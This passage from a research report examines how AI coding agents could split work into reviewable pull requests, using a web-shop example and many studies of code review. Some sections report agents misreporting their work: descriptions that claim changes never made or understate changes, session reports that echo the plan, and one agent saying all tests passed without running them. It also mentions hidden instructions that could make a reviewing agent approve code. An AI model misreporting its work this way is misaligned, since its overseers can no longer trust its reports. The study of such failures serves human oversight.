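If the owner notices the leak on Friday, she can refuse Friday's change. But she may prefer to drop the login and take the addresses out of the spreadsheet. By then the warehouse has been printing labels from it for two days, and removing the addresses would stop the printing. On Monday she could have asked for a separate label page with little extra work.

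Software teams have a similar problem when they build one change on top of another that is still under review. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) studied 29,580 such chains in 15 projects but did not count defects. Changes in a chain took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size. Developers may use chains mainly for difficult work, which would explain part of the delay. If the author abandons an early change, the later ones are stuck until the author rebuilds them on something else.

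Accepted code also influences what agents write next. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents write less secure code when related code in the project is already insecure. The paper also predicts that flaws will multiply over many changes, but its experiments each covered only a single step. The prediction is plausible for the shop, since an agent that builds a refunds page next month may well copy how the export page handles logins.

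The leak is even harder to notice if the warehouse manager, who doesn't know about the network, approves the addresses and an IT contractor, who doesn't know what the spreadsheet contains, approves the change to the login. Even a single reviewer who can see all the files may struggle to judge their combined effect. In a survey reported in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), 37.7 per cent of reviewers said they had difficulty judging the overall impact of a pull request that changes several files.

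### How often reviewers look beyond the change

A reviewer who knows the shop well might still comment on Friday's pull request that the export page now contains addresses. In October 2026, Sabry Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* measured how often reviewers mention code outside the change. His software extracted file and function names from 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and looked them up in the project as it was before the change. In 6.5 per cent of the comments, such as "Use rootedParentOf util function", a name matched existing code that the pull request had not touched.

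When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated projects of similar size, only 1.1 to 1.4 per cent of comments matched, so coincidence explains few of the matches. The true share is probably higher than 6.5 per cent. In a checked sample of comments on agents' pull requests, the software found only 59 per cent of such references, and 82 per cent of those it reported were right. Correcting for both errors gives roughly 9 per cent (6.5 × 0.82 ÷ 0.59), though the 59 per cent figure is based on very few cases.

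The odds of such a comment rose by about 35 per cent for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in a project. The pattern was similar for pull requests written by people.

Reviewers therefore use knowledge that the diff doesn't contain. But most of these comments point the author to something to look at, reuse, follow or update, and they don't show how many harmful combinations reviewers overlooked. The software also searched only code already in the project, so if all three of the shop's pull requests had been open at once, it would not have counted a comment on one that mentioned new code in another.

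### Overviews and running totals

The agent can give the owner an overview to approve before it starts. If she had asked for all three changes at once, one sentence would have been enough: "When this is finished, anyone on the office network can download customers' addresses." An overview that only listed the three tasks would have looked as harmless as the three pull requests did. An overview also can't cover requests she hasn't made yet.

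Overviews of finished work have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve people check an agent's answers using a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. They found errors faster, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

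In an earlier round, participants recognised 65 per cent of the wrong answers when given a list of requirements and assumptions, and 39 per cent when given a flowchart of the agent's steps. The difference may not be reliable, because the tasks were not the same and this round also had only twelve participants. However, those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, which supports the difference. An overview should probably describe the result rather than the steps.

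Each pull request can also state what came before it and what will follow. Developers who review changes by email have long done a simple version of this. *The List is the Process* (2019) shows messages labelled "PATCH 2/6", which tells the reader that this is the second of six related changes. *Automatic Patch Linkage Detection in Code Review* (2021) compared patches that reviewers had linked to others with patches that had no links, but it measured review time and revisions, so nobody can tell from it whether links help people find defects. A number alone wouldn't have helped the owner on Friday. She needed something like this:

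```
Already in the shop:  The order export needs a staff login.
                      Since Wednesday it contains customers' addresses.
This change:          Removes the login on the office network.
Result:               Visitors on the office Wi-Fi can download the addresses.
Still to come:        Nothing planned.
```

To write the "result" line, the agent has to know what earlier changes did, including any made in sessions it no longer remembers. It can keep a running total, a short record of the effects the owner cares about, and update it after every change. The table of who could download the spreadsheet is a running total for one such effect. Another running total could track spending. The owner may approve a software service for 40 euros a month without much thought, but twelve such services cost her 5,760 euros a year.

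Nobody appears to have tested whether running totals help reviewers. The closest evidence is the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which telling people the combined effect of an agent's earlier steps had an uncertain benefit once they already had the facts. A running total also covers only what somebody thought to track. If the owner's list includes prices and subscriptions but not access to customer data, the total won't show the leak.

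### What the agent's working record adds

Instead of summarising, the agent could hand over its whole working record, including its messages, the commands it ran and their output. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (November 2026), Luo, Gao and colleagues tested whether such records help AI reviewers. They had an AI model review each of 339 pieces of code that agents had written for 113 programming tasks, varying the material it was given. The reviewer could always see the diff and the rest of the project.

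| What the AI reviewer used besides the diff and project | Reference comments recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full record, without guidance | 25.9% |
| The full record, but only after reading the code | 27.1% |
| Evidence it selected from the record before reading the code | 27.8% |
| Only the messages between user and agent | 29.0% |
| A list of questions, each linked to evidence in the record | 30.4% |

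The four selective or guided methods recovered 4 to 7 percentage points more than the diff alone. The full record without guidance added less than 3 points and helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review program. Reviewers who had the full record opened only about a tenth of it.

A record can help reviewers by giving them specific claims to check. In one case, an agent wrote that its new way of converting data would still follow developers' custom rules. The AI reviewer tested this claim with a rule that should always return 999 and got 1, so the claim was wrong.

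No people reviewed code in this comparison. A language model wrote the 882 reference comments by checking each agent's code against a correct solution that the reviewers never saw. The same method had recovered about 81 per cent of people's comments on a separate set of pull requests, so the reference comments probably resemble human concerns. The reviewers without a record also got no description of the task, so part of the gain may come from knowing what the user wanted. Luo and colleagues did not measure false alarms, and even the best reviewing method missed about 70 per cent of the reference comments.

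People may benefit from selection and layout as well. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about agents' records faster and more accurately with a visual display than with the raw log. But the owner could not learn what happened on Wednesday from a record of Friday's work alone, however well laid out.

### Whether to believe the agent's description

Overviews, running totals and statements about earlier changes are useful only if they are true, and the agent usually writes them. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a clear mismatch in 1.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for one agent to 8.7 per cent for another.

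That rate is low, but their measure is crude. It checks whether the description is long enough for the amount of code, whether the kinds of file it mentions were changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. It missed 45 per cent of the clear mismatches in a sample that people labelled. The wording-based scores in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* also suggest that agents' descriptions generally fit their code. But a description can fit most of a 1,400-line change and still omit the 30 lines that delete customer records.

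Gong and colleagues also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4 per cent, the description claimed a change that the agent had not made, and in 22.0 per cent it understated how much had changed. The understatements are more worrying for the shop's owner, because she can check whether a claimed change was made but has no reason to look for one that the agent never mentioned.

The report an agent writes at the end of a session leaves out much more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with logs of what coding agents had done in thousands of real sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. A report has to be shorter than the log, so leaving actions out is not a fault in itself. It is more troubling that the further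 an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. An owner who approved the plan would then read a report that seems to confirm the agent followed it.

Agents sometimes make claims that their logs don't support. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63. They had chosen the claims to cover different verdicts from an AI checker, so 63 in 99 is not a general error rate. The checker, a small model from 2025, had accepted 37 of those 63. A stronger model might do better, but asking one AI model whether another's report is true is not a sufficient safeguard.

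Meta has tried describing changes without relying on the agent's own account. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model works out from the conversation what the developer wanted, while another describes the change from the diff alone. The system then scores how far the two differ. Developers who saw the score reduced the mismatch by about 6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than those who didn't. They had chosen whether to use the display, so the score may not have caused the difference. The study did not test whether reviewers found more defects.

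This method would probably catch an unrequested deletion of customer records. It would not catch the leak, because the owner asked for all three changes and the agent made exactly those. An overview that just joins the descriptions of the parts would also miss the leak. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends training agents to describe the full set of changes instead of combining their commit messages. In the shop example, the combined messages would be three accurate sentences, none of which mentions that visitors can see addresses.

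The agent should take the facts in its overview from a program wherever it can. For example, a program can list every page that opens without a login and the customer data on each. The agent can then explain what the list means, and the owner can check the explanation against the list.

### A last review of the combined result

The owner could also review everything together at the end. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested AI reviewers on the combined result of ordinary-looking tasks that together created a security flaw. They still approved about a quarter of the flawed results. Human reviewers might perform differently, and they would also have to read a much larger change than any of its parts.

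The owner needs answers to only a few questions about the finished shop, though, such as who can see customer data, what customers pay and which actions can't be undone. She can get them without rereading every line. The agent can answer the first by testing it. On a test copy of the shop with invented customers, it opens the export page without logging in, as a visitor would. If the spreadsheet downloads, the owner has clear evidence of the leak that she can understand without reading code.

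The agent should run this test before she decides on Friday's change, and again whenever a change affects who can open a page or what the page shows. If the review waited until the end of the month, a visitor might already have downloaded customers' addresses. Once she knows about the leak, the agent can easily fix it by keeping the login on pages that contain customer data and removing it from the rest. The warehouse would still get its labels, and staff would type their passwords less often.

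## The case for training agents to divide their work, and the objections

An agent that keeps the deletion of customer records apart from the renaming, and tests the export page before Friday's decision, does work that the shop's owner never asked for. Its developer would have to train it to behave that way. The case for doing so needs four premises:

1. People will go on checking some of what agents do.
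2. Their reviews catch enough to be worth designing for.
3. Agents do not already divide their work well.
4. Users cannot get the same result just by giving instructions.

### Will people go on checking?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most code because coding agents can now do everything that teams want from a review, which is to find defects, enforce a common style, pass on knowledge and keep colleagues aware of changes. A human reviewer reads a diff, while an agent can take in the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function involved. If the agent finds a fault, it can repair it and run the tests at once, and it is equally careful at any time of day or week. It can also explain each change to the rest of the team, which Monperrus considers more dependable than a busy colleague's comments.

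Monperrus thinks that the usual arrangement of agents writing code and people reviewing it is a dead end. Code from a language model tends to look right even when it's wrong, so reviewers approve it because it reads well and passes the tests. Agents also write faster than people can read, so the review queue grows and reviewers hurry. Developers at large companies already spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working time on review. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but a reviewer's time costs as much as before. Monperrus believes that the cost of reviewing routine changes now exceeds the benefit.

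In Monperrus's scheme, an independent agent reviews each change, and a person steps in only if that agent is unsure or the change exceeds a set level of risk. He considers several objections. A reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, so he would require several different agents to agree, with specialised models for security. He would settle design questions in design documents, and privacy and fairness questions when a team sets its requirements. He concedes that nobody has a full defence against a contributor who hides instructions in the code to make the reviewing agent approve it.

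Monperrus ran no experiment, and some of his main evidence comes from a benchmark in which agents repair bugs that somebody has already reported, which doesn't test whether they can notice unreported ones. But agents have improved a great deal since those results, so it would be unwise to base the case for human review on the bugs they miss. A better reply to Monperrus is that some decisions depend on facts or wishes that the agents don't know about. For example, five agents may correctly agree that no code uses a shop's old customer records, without any of them knowing that the tax office may ask for those records.

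Monperrus allows for this by proposing that humans would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, code for which a named person is legally responsible, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The record deletion and the new rounding both belong on that list. His scheme therefore needs agents that divide their work well. If the 30 lines that delete records are part of a 1,400-line pull request, the reviewing agent has to either hold up all 1,400 lines until the owner decides or let the deletion through with the rest.

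Organisations disagree about how much people should still review. Newman and colleagues mention a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to agents forbid human review of code, while the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require a person to review every pull request. Some contributors have already given up much of the checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

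Some agents' work gets no review once it reaches the project. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 33,707 pull requests by agents, projects merged 28 per cent within a minute. Nobody can read much code in that time, although the person who set the task may have read it before opening the pull request.

Most developers, however, still want a person to judge whether a change is ready to ship. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about who should do each of 19 tasks. Of the 170 users of coding agents who answered the question about shipping, 86 per cent said that a person should mainly or wholly make that judgement. They were much more willing to let the agent share in the review itself. For finding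 gaps and risks in a change, 36 per cent preferred a person, 36 per cent preferred the agent, and 28 per cent wanted both to do it about equally.

Reviewers are also looking for different things. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 per cent said that their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, while 14 per cent disagreed, and 56 per cent said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. So people will probably go on checking a shrinking share of agents' work, mostly to see whether it is what they wanted. The argument for dividing the work needs no more review than that, and as people see fewer lines, it becomes more important that those lines are the ones that need their judgement.

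### Does review catch enough?

People may keep reviewing without doing much good. The best evidence for this worry comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year.

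| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled as well, and the company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI tools. About half of all pull requests got a human approval without a comment, both before and after. Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If people looked at much less and reverts did not increase, perhaps their reviews had never caught much, and there is little point in training agents to make reviewing easier.

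But a low revert rate is evidence about only one kind of failure. Before a team reverts a change, somebody has to notice the damage, trace it to that change, and decide that undoing the change is better than writing a repair. This might happen within an hour if the change stopped customers from paying, but it may never happen if the change made refunds a cent too high. Reverting a change also can't restore customer records that it deleted.

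The share of pull requests that are reverts can also fall while the number of reverts grows. Suppose a team merges 1,000 pull requests a month, of which 20 are reverts, and later merges 1,800, of which 28 are reverts. The share has dropped from 2 to 1.6 per cent, but the team is undoing 40 per cent more changes than before. The growth rates in this example come from He and colleagues, who estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, a developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts.

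They also looked for signs of hasty repairs. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But over the whole study, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while features grew 2.1-fold. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they can't rule out problems that reverts don't reveal. That seems right. The study also can't separate the effect of less human review from that of the AI review that replaced it. If the AI tools caught what people used to catch, the result supports Monperrus's scheme, but it doesn't show that review is useless.

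More direct evidence comes from the changes made to agents' code before a project accepts it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, of which projects merged 475. In 102 of the merged ones, or about 21 per cent, somebody fixed a bug between the first version and the merge. Some of these fixes may have followed a failed test or the author's own second look rather than a reviewer's comment.

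Other figures suggest that many reviews are thin. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 merged pull requests by agents, and about 74 per cent of the merged requests went in without modification. There may have been nothing wrong with them, in which case clearer requests would make little difference, or reviewers may have been unable to take in what they received. In the experiment with planted defects, reviewers caught more than half of those in the small change. This is better evidence of what reviewers can catch under good conditions than of what an overloaded team catches today. An agent that divides its work well would be trying to create those good conditions.

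### Do agents already divide their work well?

Watanabe and colleagues compared the Claude Code pull requests with ones the same people had written for the same projects without it. They sorted a sample of each by purpose and found that 39.9 per cent of the 213 made with the agent had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2 per cent of the 221 made without it.

The 39.9 per cent figure overstates the agent's tendency to tangle changes, perhaps by a lot. The most common combinations were a new feature with tests, a restructuring with tests, and a bug fix with tests. Tests usually belong with the code they check, so many of these pull requests were probably divided correctly. The agent also added tests more often than people did, in 18.8 per cent of its pull requests compared with 4.5 per cent of theirs.

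The study also lists excessive size among the top reasons for rejection and advises developers to split large pull requests, but it bases this on very few cases. Projects rejected 92 of the agent's pull requests, 59 of them without giving a reason and only three for being too large. A maintainer closed one of the three in favour of "smaller, more focused PRs", which shows that the problem occurs but not that it is common. At the median, the agent's pull requests added 48 lines and the human ones 24, and both changed two files.

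Dao and colleagues counted the reviews and comments on each pull request, then trained a program to pick out the top fifth using what is visible when someone opens a pull request. Given one pull request from the top fifth and one from the rest, the program ranked the first higher about 96 per cent of the time, and line count alone did so 93 per cent of the time. In projects the program had not seen before, the figures dropped to 83 and 65 per cent. Large changes do take more of reviewers' effort, but line count alone is a much poorer guide in an unfamiliar project.

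They also found that 3.8 per cent of the pull requests with human feedback were later rejected and received no further work for two weeks. Large changes across many files that came without a plan were the most likely to end this way. The researchers detected plans by searching for words such as "plan:" and "steps:", so a plan may partly indicate a careful user.

All these pull requests come from early agents. Watanabe and colleagues collected theirs between February and April 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's newest model. Dao and colleagues used a 2025 dataset covering Codex, Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot. Agents have since become far better at writing code, and they may also have become better at dividing their work.

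More recent figures show little sign of that. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines as AI came to write most of the code, and the share of pull requests with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers in the summer of 2026, and 60 per cent said they encountered oversized changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 13 per cent said less often. Neither study shows whether the agent or its user was responsible. Someone who asks for a whole feature at once and submits whatever comes back will produce large pull requests with almost any agent. Current agents may plausibly divide their work badly when nobody tells them how, but none of these studies tested how an agent divides a task with several purposes.

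### Could users simply ask?

Experienced developers have managed to divide work without a specially trained agent. Ververs and colleagues analysed what four well-known developers wrote about their use of coding agents in 2025, and found no case where any of them left the dividing to the agent. Armin Ronacher wrote that he creates "PR-sized chunks that I can review". Mitchell Hashimoto gave his agent part of a feature at a time, because smaller pieces are easier to review and understand. Peter Steinberger considered the "blast radius" of each change, including how many files it would touch, because several big changes at once are hard to separate or undo.

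By 2026 many developers expected the agent to divide work into pieces a person can review. In the survey, 43 per cent of agent users said that this should be mainly or wholly the agent's job, 27 per cent gave it to a person, and 30 per cent gave it to both equally. Among people who did not use coding agents, 55 per cent gave it to a person. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63 per cent of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

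The four developers show that a skilled user can get reviewable pieces by asking for them, but they already knew where to divide the work. The shop's owner could not have asked for the new rounding in a separate pull request, because she didn't know her shop's code rounded anything. Even a skilled user can only divide the work she foresees, and the agent discovers much of the work along the way.

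The simplest instruction is a written size limit. A project can put "no pull request over 400 lines" in the file of instructions its agents read, and have a program reject anything longer. Everyone can see the rule, and the team can change it quickly. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18 per cent of developers had used or seen a block on pull requests above a certain size or complexity, and 11 per cent ranked it among the two most helpful measures they knew. So most developers who had encountered such a block seem to have valued it.

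Such a limit would block the shop's harmless renaming but allow the deletion of records. Agents may also apply it too literally. One developer told Newman and colleagues that agents sometimes stick to documented decisions that "were never intended to be that strict". Dao and colleagues recommend flagging agents' pull requests that add more than 500 lines. They admit that a size limit could penalise large changes that a project needs, and suggest a way to grant exceptions.

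A longer instruction could explain how to decide where to divide the work, and current agents could probably follow it. But someone would have to write it for every project, and the people it would help most know the least about what to write.

A trained habit would reach those people without their having to ask, and an agent could apply it to emails and bookings as well as code. But people can't read a habit in a file, and developers can't correct a bad one as quickly as they can edit a line of text. If training rewarded the wrong thing, such as the number of pull requests, agents might learn to split their work unnecessarily. They wouldn't necessarily do so, since the developers in the study by He and colleagues had a target for the number of pull requests and their pull requests got larger. It probably makes sense to train a default that written instructions can override, so that a team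 that wants a whole migration in one pull request can ask for it.

AI companies already publish guidance on how their agents should treat the people who supervise them. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic notes that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks. It wants Claude to reduce the delay by finding a way to ask someone a question, or by making its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It also wants Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. In its December 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks an agent to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which covers when to pause for clarification or approval. It also asks the agent to take care over side effects, especially irreversible ones.

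In these versions, neither company tells its agents how large a unit of review should be or how to divide their work for a reviewer. The shop's agent could follow both documents, asking before it deletes any records and making sure the owner can undo everything else, and still send her the other 1,370 lines as one pull request, with the new rounding somewhere in the middle.

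## Measuring whether an agent's requests can be reviewed

To train an agent to divide its work well, a company first needs a way to tell a good division from a bad one. Suppose two agents move the web shop to the new payment provider and write the same 1,400 lines, but one sends them as a single pull request and the other as four. A test could compare the two agents in any of four ways.

| What the test measures | How it would work in the shop | What it leaves open |
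| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct code | Run payments and refunds on a test copy of the shop | How the agents divided the work, since both get the same score |
| Agreement with a human's division | Compare each agent's pull requests with those of an experienced developer | Whether the developer's division helps anyone |
| Usefulness to a later worker | Have somebody repair a fault months later, using the project's history | Whether a reviewer could have caught the fault earlier |
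| Defects found by reviewers | Plant defects in the 1,400 lines and count how many each reviewer finds | Whether the result holds for other work and other reviewers |

Counting the defects that reviewers find is the only direct way to measure review, and nobody appears to have done this for work that an agent divided. The existing benchmarks measure the other three things.

A correct result doesn't show that an agent divided the work well. In one experiment in *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems that break naturally into three steps, such as (3 + 4) × (10 − 2). It got every answer right whether it planned the steps or answered in one go, but its score for matching the expected division was 1.00 when it planned and 0.37 when it didn't.

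### Agreement with a developer's commits

In July 2026, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026), in *AtomicCommitBench*, tested how closely agents' divisions match those of developers. They prepared each task as follows:

1. Find between two and eight consecutive commits by one developer, each made within 48 hours of the one before.
2. Squash them, which means combining them into a single diff, and hide the original commits.
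3. Cut the diff into hunks, which are unbroken blocks of changed lines.
4. Give an agent the diff and the project as it was before, and ask for a reviewable sequence of commits.

The agent can't alter any code. It decides how many commits to make, which hunks go into each, and what order the commits go in. Lin and colleagues set this task with 800 changes from ten well-known Python projects. The median change had 12 hunks in six files. In 35 per cent of the changes, at least one file contained hunks from different commits, and 60 per cent of the original commits touched more than one file. An agent therefore can't do well just by making one commit per file.

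Each answer received three scores. The simplest is the share of steps that apply cleanly, meaning that they don't call for changes to lines that an earlier step should have added but didn't.

To compare the agent's grouping with the developer's, they used the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Suppose part of the shop's change has six hunks:

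| Hunk | Developer's commit | Agent's commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding of charges | A | A |
| Test of charges | A | A |
| Calculation of refunds | A | B |
| Sending payments to the provider | B | B |
| Sending refunds to the provider | B | B |
| Test of the provider code | B | B |

Six hunks make 15 pairs. The developer put both hunks in the same commit for 6 of these pairs, and the agent did so for 7. They agree on 4 of them: the first two hunks, and the three pairs among the last three. If someone shuffled the hunks at random but kept the sizes of the commits, the expected overlap would be 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8 pairs. The index treats the average of 6 and 7 as the highest possible overlap, and calculates how far the agent got from chance towards that maximum:

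```
ARI = (4 - 2.8) / (6.5 - 2.8) = 0.32
```

Putting all six hunks into one commit would score 0, and so would giving each hunk its own commit.

Suppose the agent had instead kept the refunds with the rounding but put the test of charges with the provider code. One hunk is again in the wrong commit, so the ARI is again 0.32. The index gives all misplaced pairs the same weight, but this mistake matters much less to the owner. It is only untidy, whereas separating refunds from rounding can hide the cent that the shop overpays.

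Lin and colleagues' other score, test-failure containment, doesn't depend on the developer's commits. They undo each of the agent's commits in turn, leaving the others in place, and rerun the tests. The score is the share of the resulting test failures that occur for only one of the commits. For example, if the code for charges is all in one commit, only undoing that commit breaks the test of charges, but if the agent spread the code over two commits, undoing either may break the test. They could calculate the score for only 151 of the 800 changes, because the others had no suitable tests.

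| Who divided the change | Agreement with the developer (ARI) | Test-failure containment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| The original developer | 1 by definition | 0.92 |

Almost every step applied cleanly, with a score of at least 0.988 for every method except random division. Average agreement with the developers varied more, from 0.03 for the weakest method to 0.46 for GPT-5.4. A simple rule of one commit per file scored 0.34, better than two of the four models. On the 160 hardest changes, GPT-5.4 still scored 0.41, while Kimi K2.5 fell to 0.12. The agents often combined unrelated edits in the same file, or put a test with the nearest edit instead of with the code it checked.

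A score of 0.46 is not necessarily poor, because the benchmark has only one human division of each change, and nobody knows how closely a second competent developer would have matched it. GPT-5.4's divisions matched GLM-5's more closely (0.59) than either model's matched the developers'. GPT-5.4's divisions also confined test failures about as well as the developers' did, which suggests that many of its different choices were reasonable. The developers may not have had a reviewer in mind, since people often commit in the order they happen to work.

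These results show that some agents can divide finished work tolerably well when asked. The benchmark doesn't show what they do when nobody asks, or how they divide work while they are still writing it. The four models tested were also out of date by the end of 2026, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones.

Lin and colleagues also made artificial tasks by combining commits from unrelated changes, and a simple sorting program scored 0.33 higher on these than on real tasks. A similar test built from unrelated changes would therefore probably make agents look better than they are. In 250 of the 800 tasks, Kimi K2.5 left out a hunk or assigned one twice. The researchers repaired these answers before scoring them, but in actual use a reviewer couldn't object to a missing hunk, such as one that deletes customer records, because they would never see it.

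### Usefulness to a later worker

A step can apply cleanly and still leave a program that crashes. The shop would crash, for example, if the two edits that replace "oldpay" with "newpay" were in separate commits. The ARI can't distinguish such a split from a harmless one, and it doesn't account for the order of the commits.

RucTangle, the method Jiang and colleagues used to keep every version runnable, also caused fewer temporary test failures than its four rivals. On average, 1.7 per cent of the tests that passed at the end had started to fail at some earlier point, compared with 16 to 32 per cent for the rivals. Leaving everything in one commit would also keep every version runnable and cause no temporary failures, so these figures are meaningful only alongside the number of commits, which for RucTangle was a median of eight per change.

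Jiang and colleagues tested how well AI agents repair code in an experiment called TangleEval. They collected 453 changes that had made previously passing tests fail. Each agent started from the same broken code, with or without a history from RucTangle. A repair counted as successful if it fixed every failing test without breaking another.

| Repairing model | Successful repairs without the history | With the history |
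| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% |

The first two models made three attempts at each of the 453 changes, and the others made one attempt at each of 150, so the figures for the first two are more reliable.

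One repair shows how a history can help. An agent had added a call that marks part of a document as processed, but the call also erased the contents before the program had read them. Without the history, Qwen3-Coder-Next deleted the call, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. With the history, it read in the commit message why the call was there and moved the call to run after the program had read the contents.

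Part of the gain probably doesn't come from the division, because RucTangle's histories came with the result of git bisect and the rival histories did not. The rival histories raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate to only 28.8 per cent and Nemotron's to between 31.3 and 32.3 per cent. Jiang and colleagues didn't test RucTangle's histories without the bisect result. When they merged commits at random until half as many were left, Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9 to 31.8 per cent. That difference of 14 repairs in 450 attempts could easily be chance.

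With the history, some repairers fixed the original failures more often but also caused new ones more often. GPT-6-Luna fixed all the original failures in 79 per cent of attempts, up from 71 per cent without the history, but it caused new failures in 43 per cent, up from 34 per cent.

Every repairer was an AI agent that knew from the failing tests that something was wrong, whereas a reviewer doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If customers complain about their refunds, the shop's developer may be able to use a clean history to find the rounding commit within minutes, even though nobody who reviewed that commit noticed the problem.

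### Willingness to merge

Some benchmarks now test more than whether an agent's code works. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe one that grades whether a project's maintainer would merge the result. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover six matters:

- whether the change solves the problem
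- whether it breaks anything else
- whether it passes the project's automatic checks
- whether its tests would catch the original fault
- whether it stays within the task
- whether the code is well designed and readable

A solution that fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) largely keeps this method but uses larger tasks. Their model solutions change 89 per cent more lines on average than those in version 1.1. At the benchmark's launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 per cent.

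Of the six criteria, the one about staying within the task is the closest to this report's subject. It can limit which files an agent touches and how many lines it changes, so an agent that renames something without being asked may lose its whole score. A language model also grades readability. But none of the criteria covers how the agent divides its change, or whether a reviewer would notice a defect in it.

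A maintainer can object to code that is easy to read and works correctly. In one of the original tasks, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but this fails the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of each long warning.

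A maintainer's willingness to merge a change doesn't show how easy the change is to review. A maintainer who knew that all 1,400 lines of the shop's change were right would merge them, however hard they were to check. If the agent put the deletion of customer records in a separate pull request and explained it clearly, the owner would see at once that she had to refuse it. That pull request should score zero for mergeability, even though it would be very easy to review.

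Making a change more mergeable may make it harder to review. Cognition now puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the user mentioned only one place. Users presumably want this, but it gives the reviewer more lines to read.

### A test with planted defects

Records of ordinary reviews don't show what reviewers missed or even whether anyone looked. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests by agents, though some people may have read the code without commenting. Agents also wrote 72 per cent of the review comments.

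The missing test is an experiment like the one by di Biase and colleagues with the arcade game, but with many more people and with an agent doing the dividing. It could go as follows:

1. An agent completes a real task that involves several purposes.
2. Researchers plant defects in the finished code and write down where they are.
3. The agent divides the work without changing a line, and a program confirms that the pieces add up to the whole.
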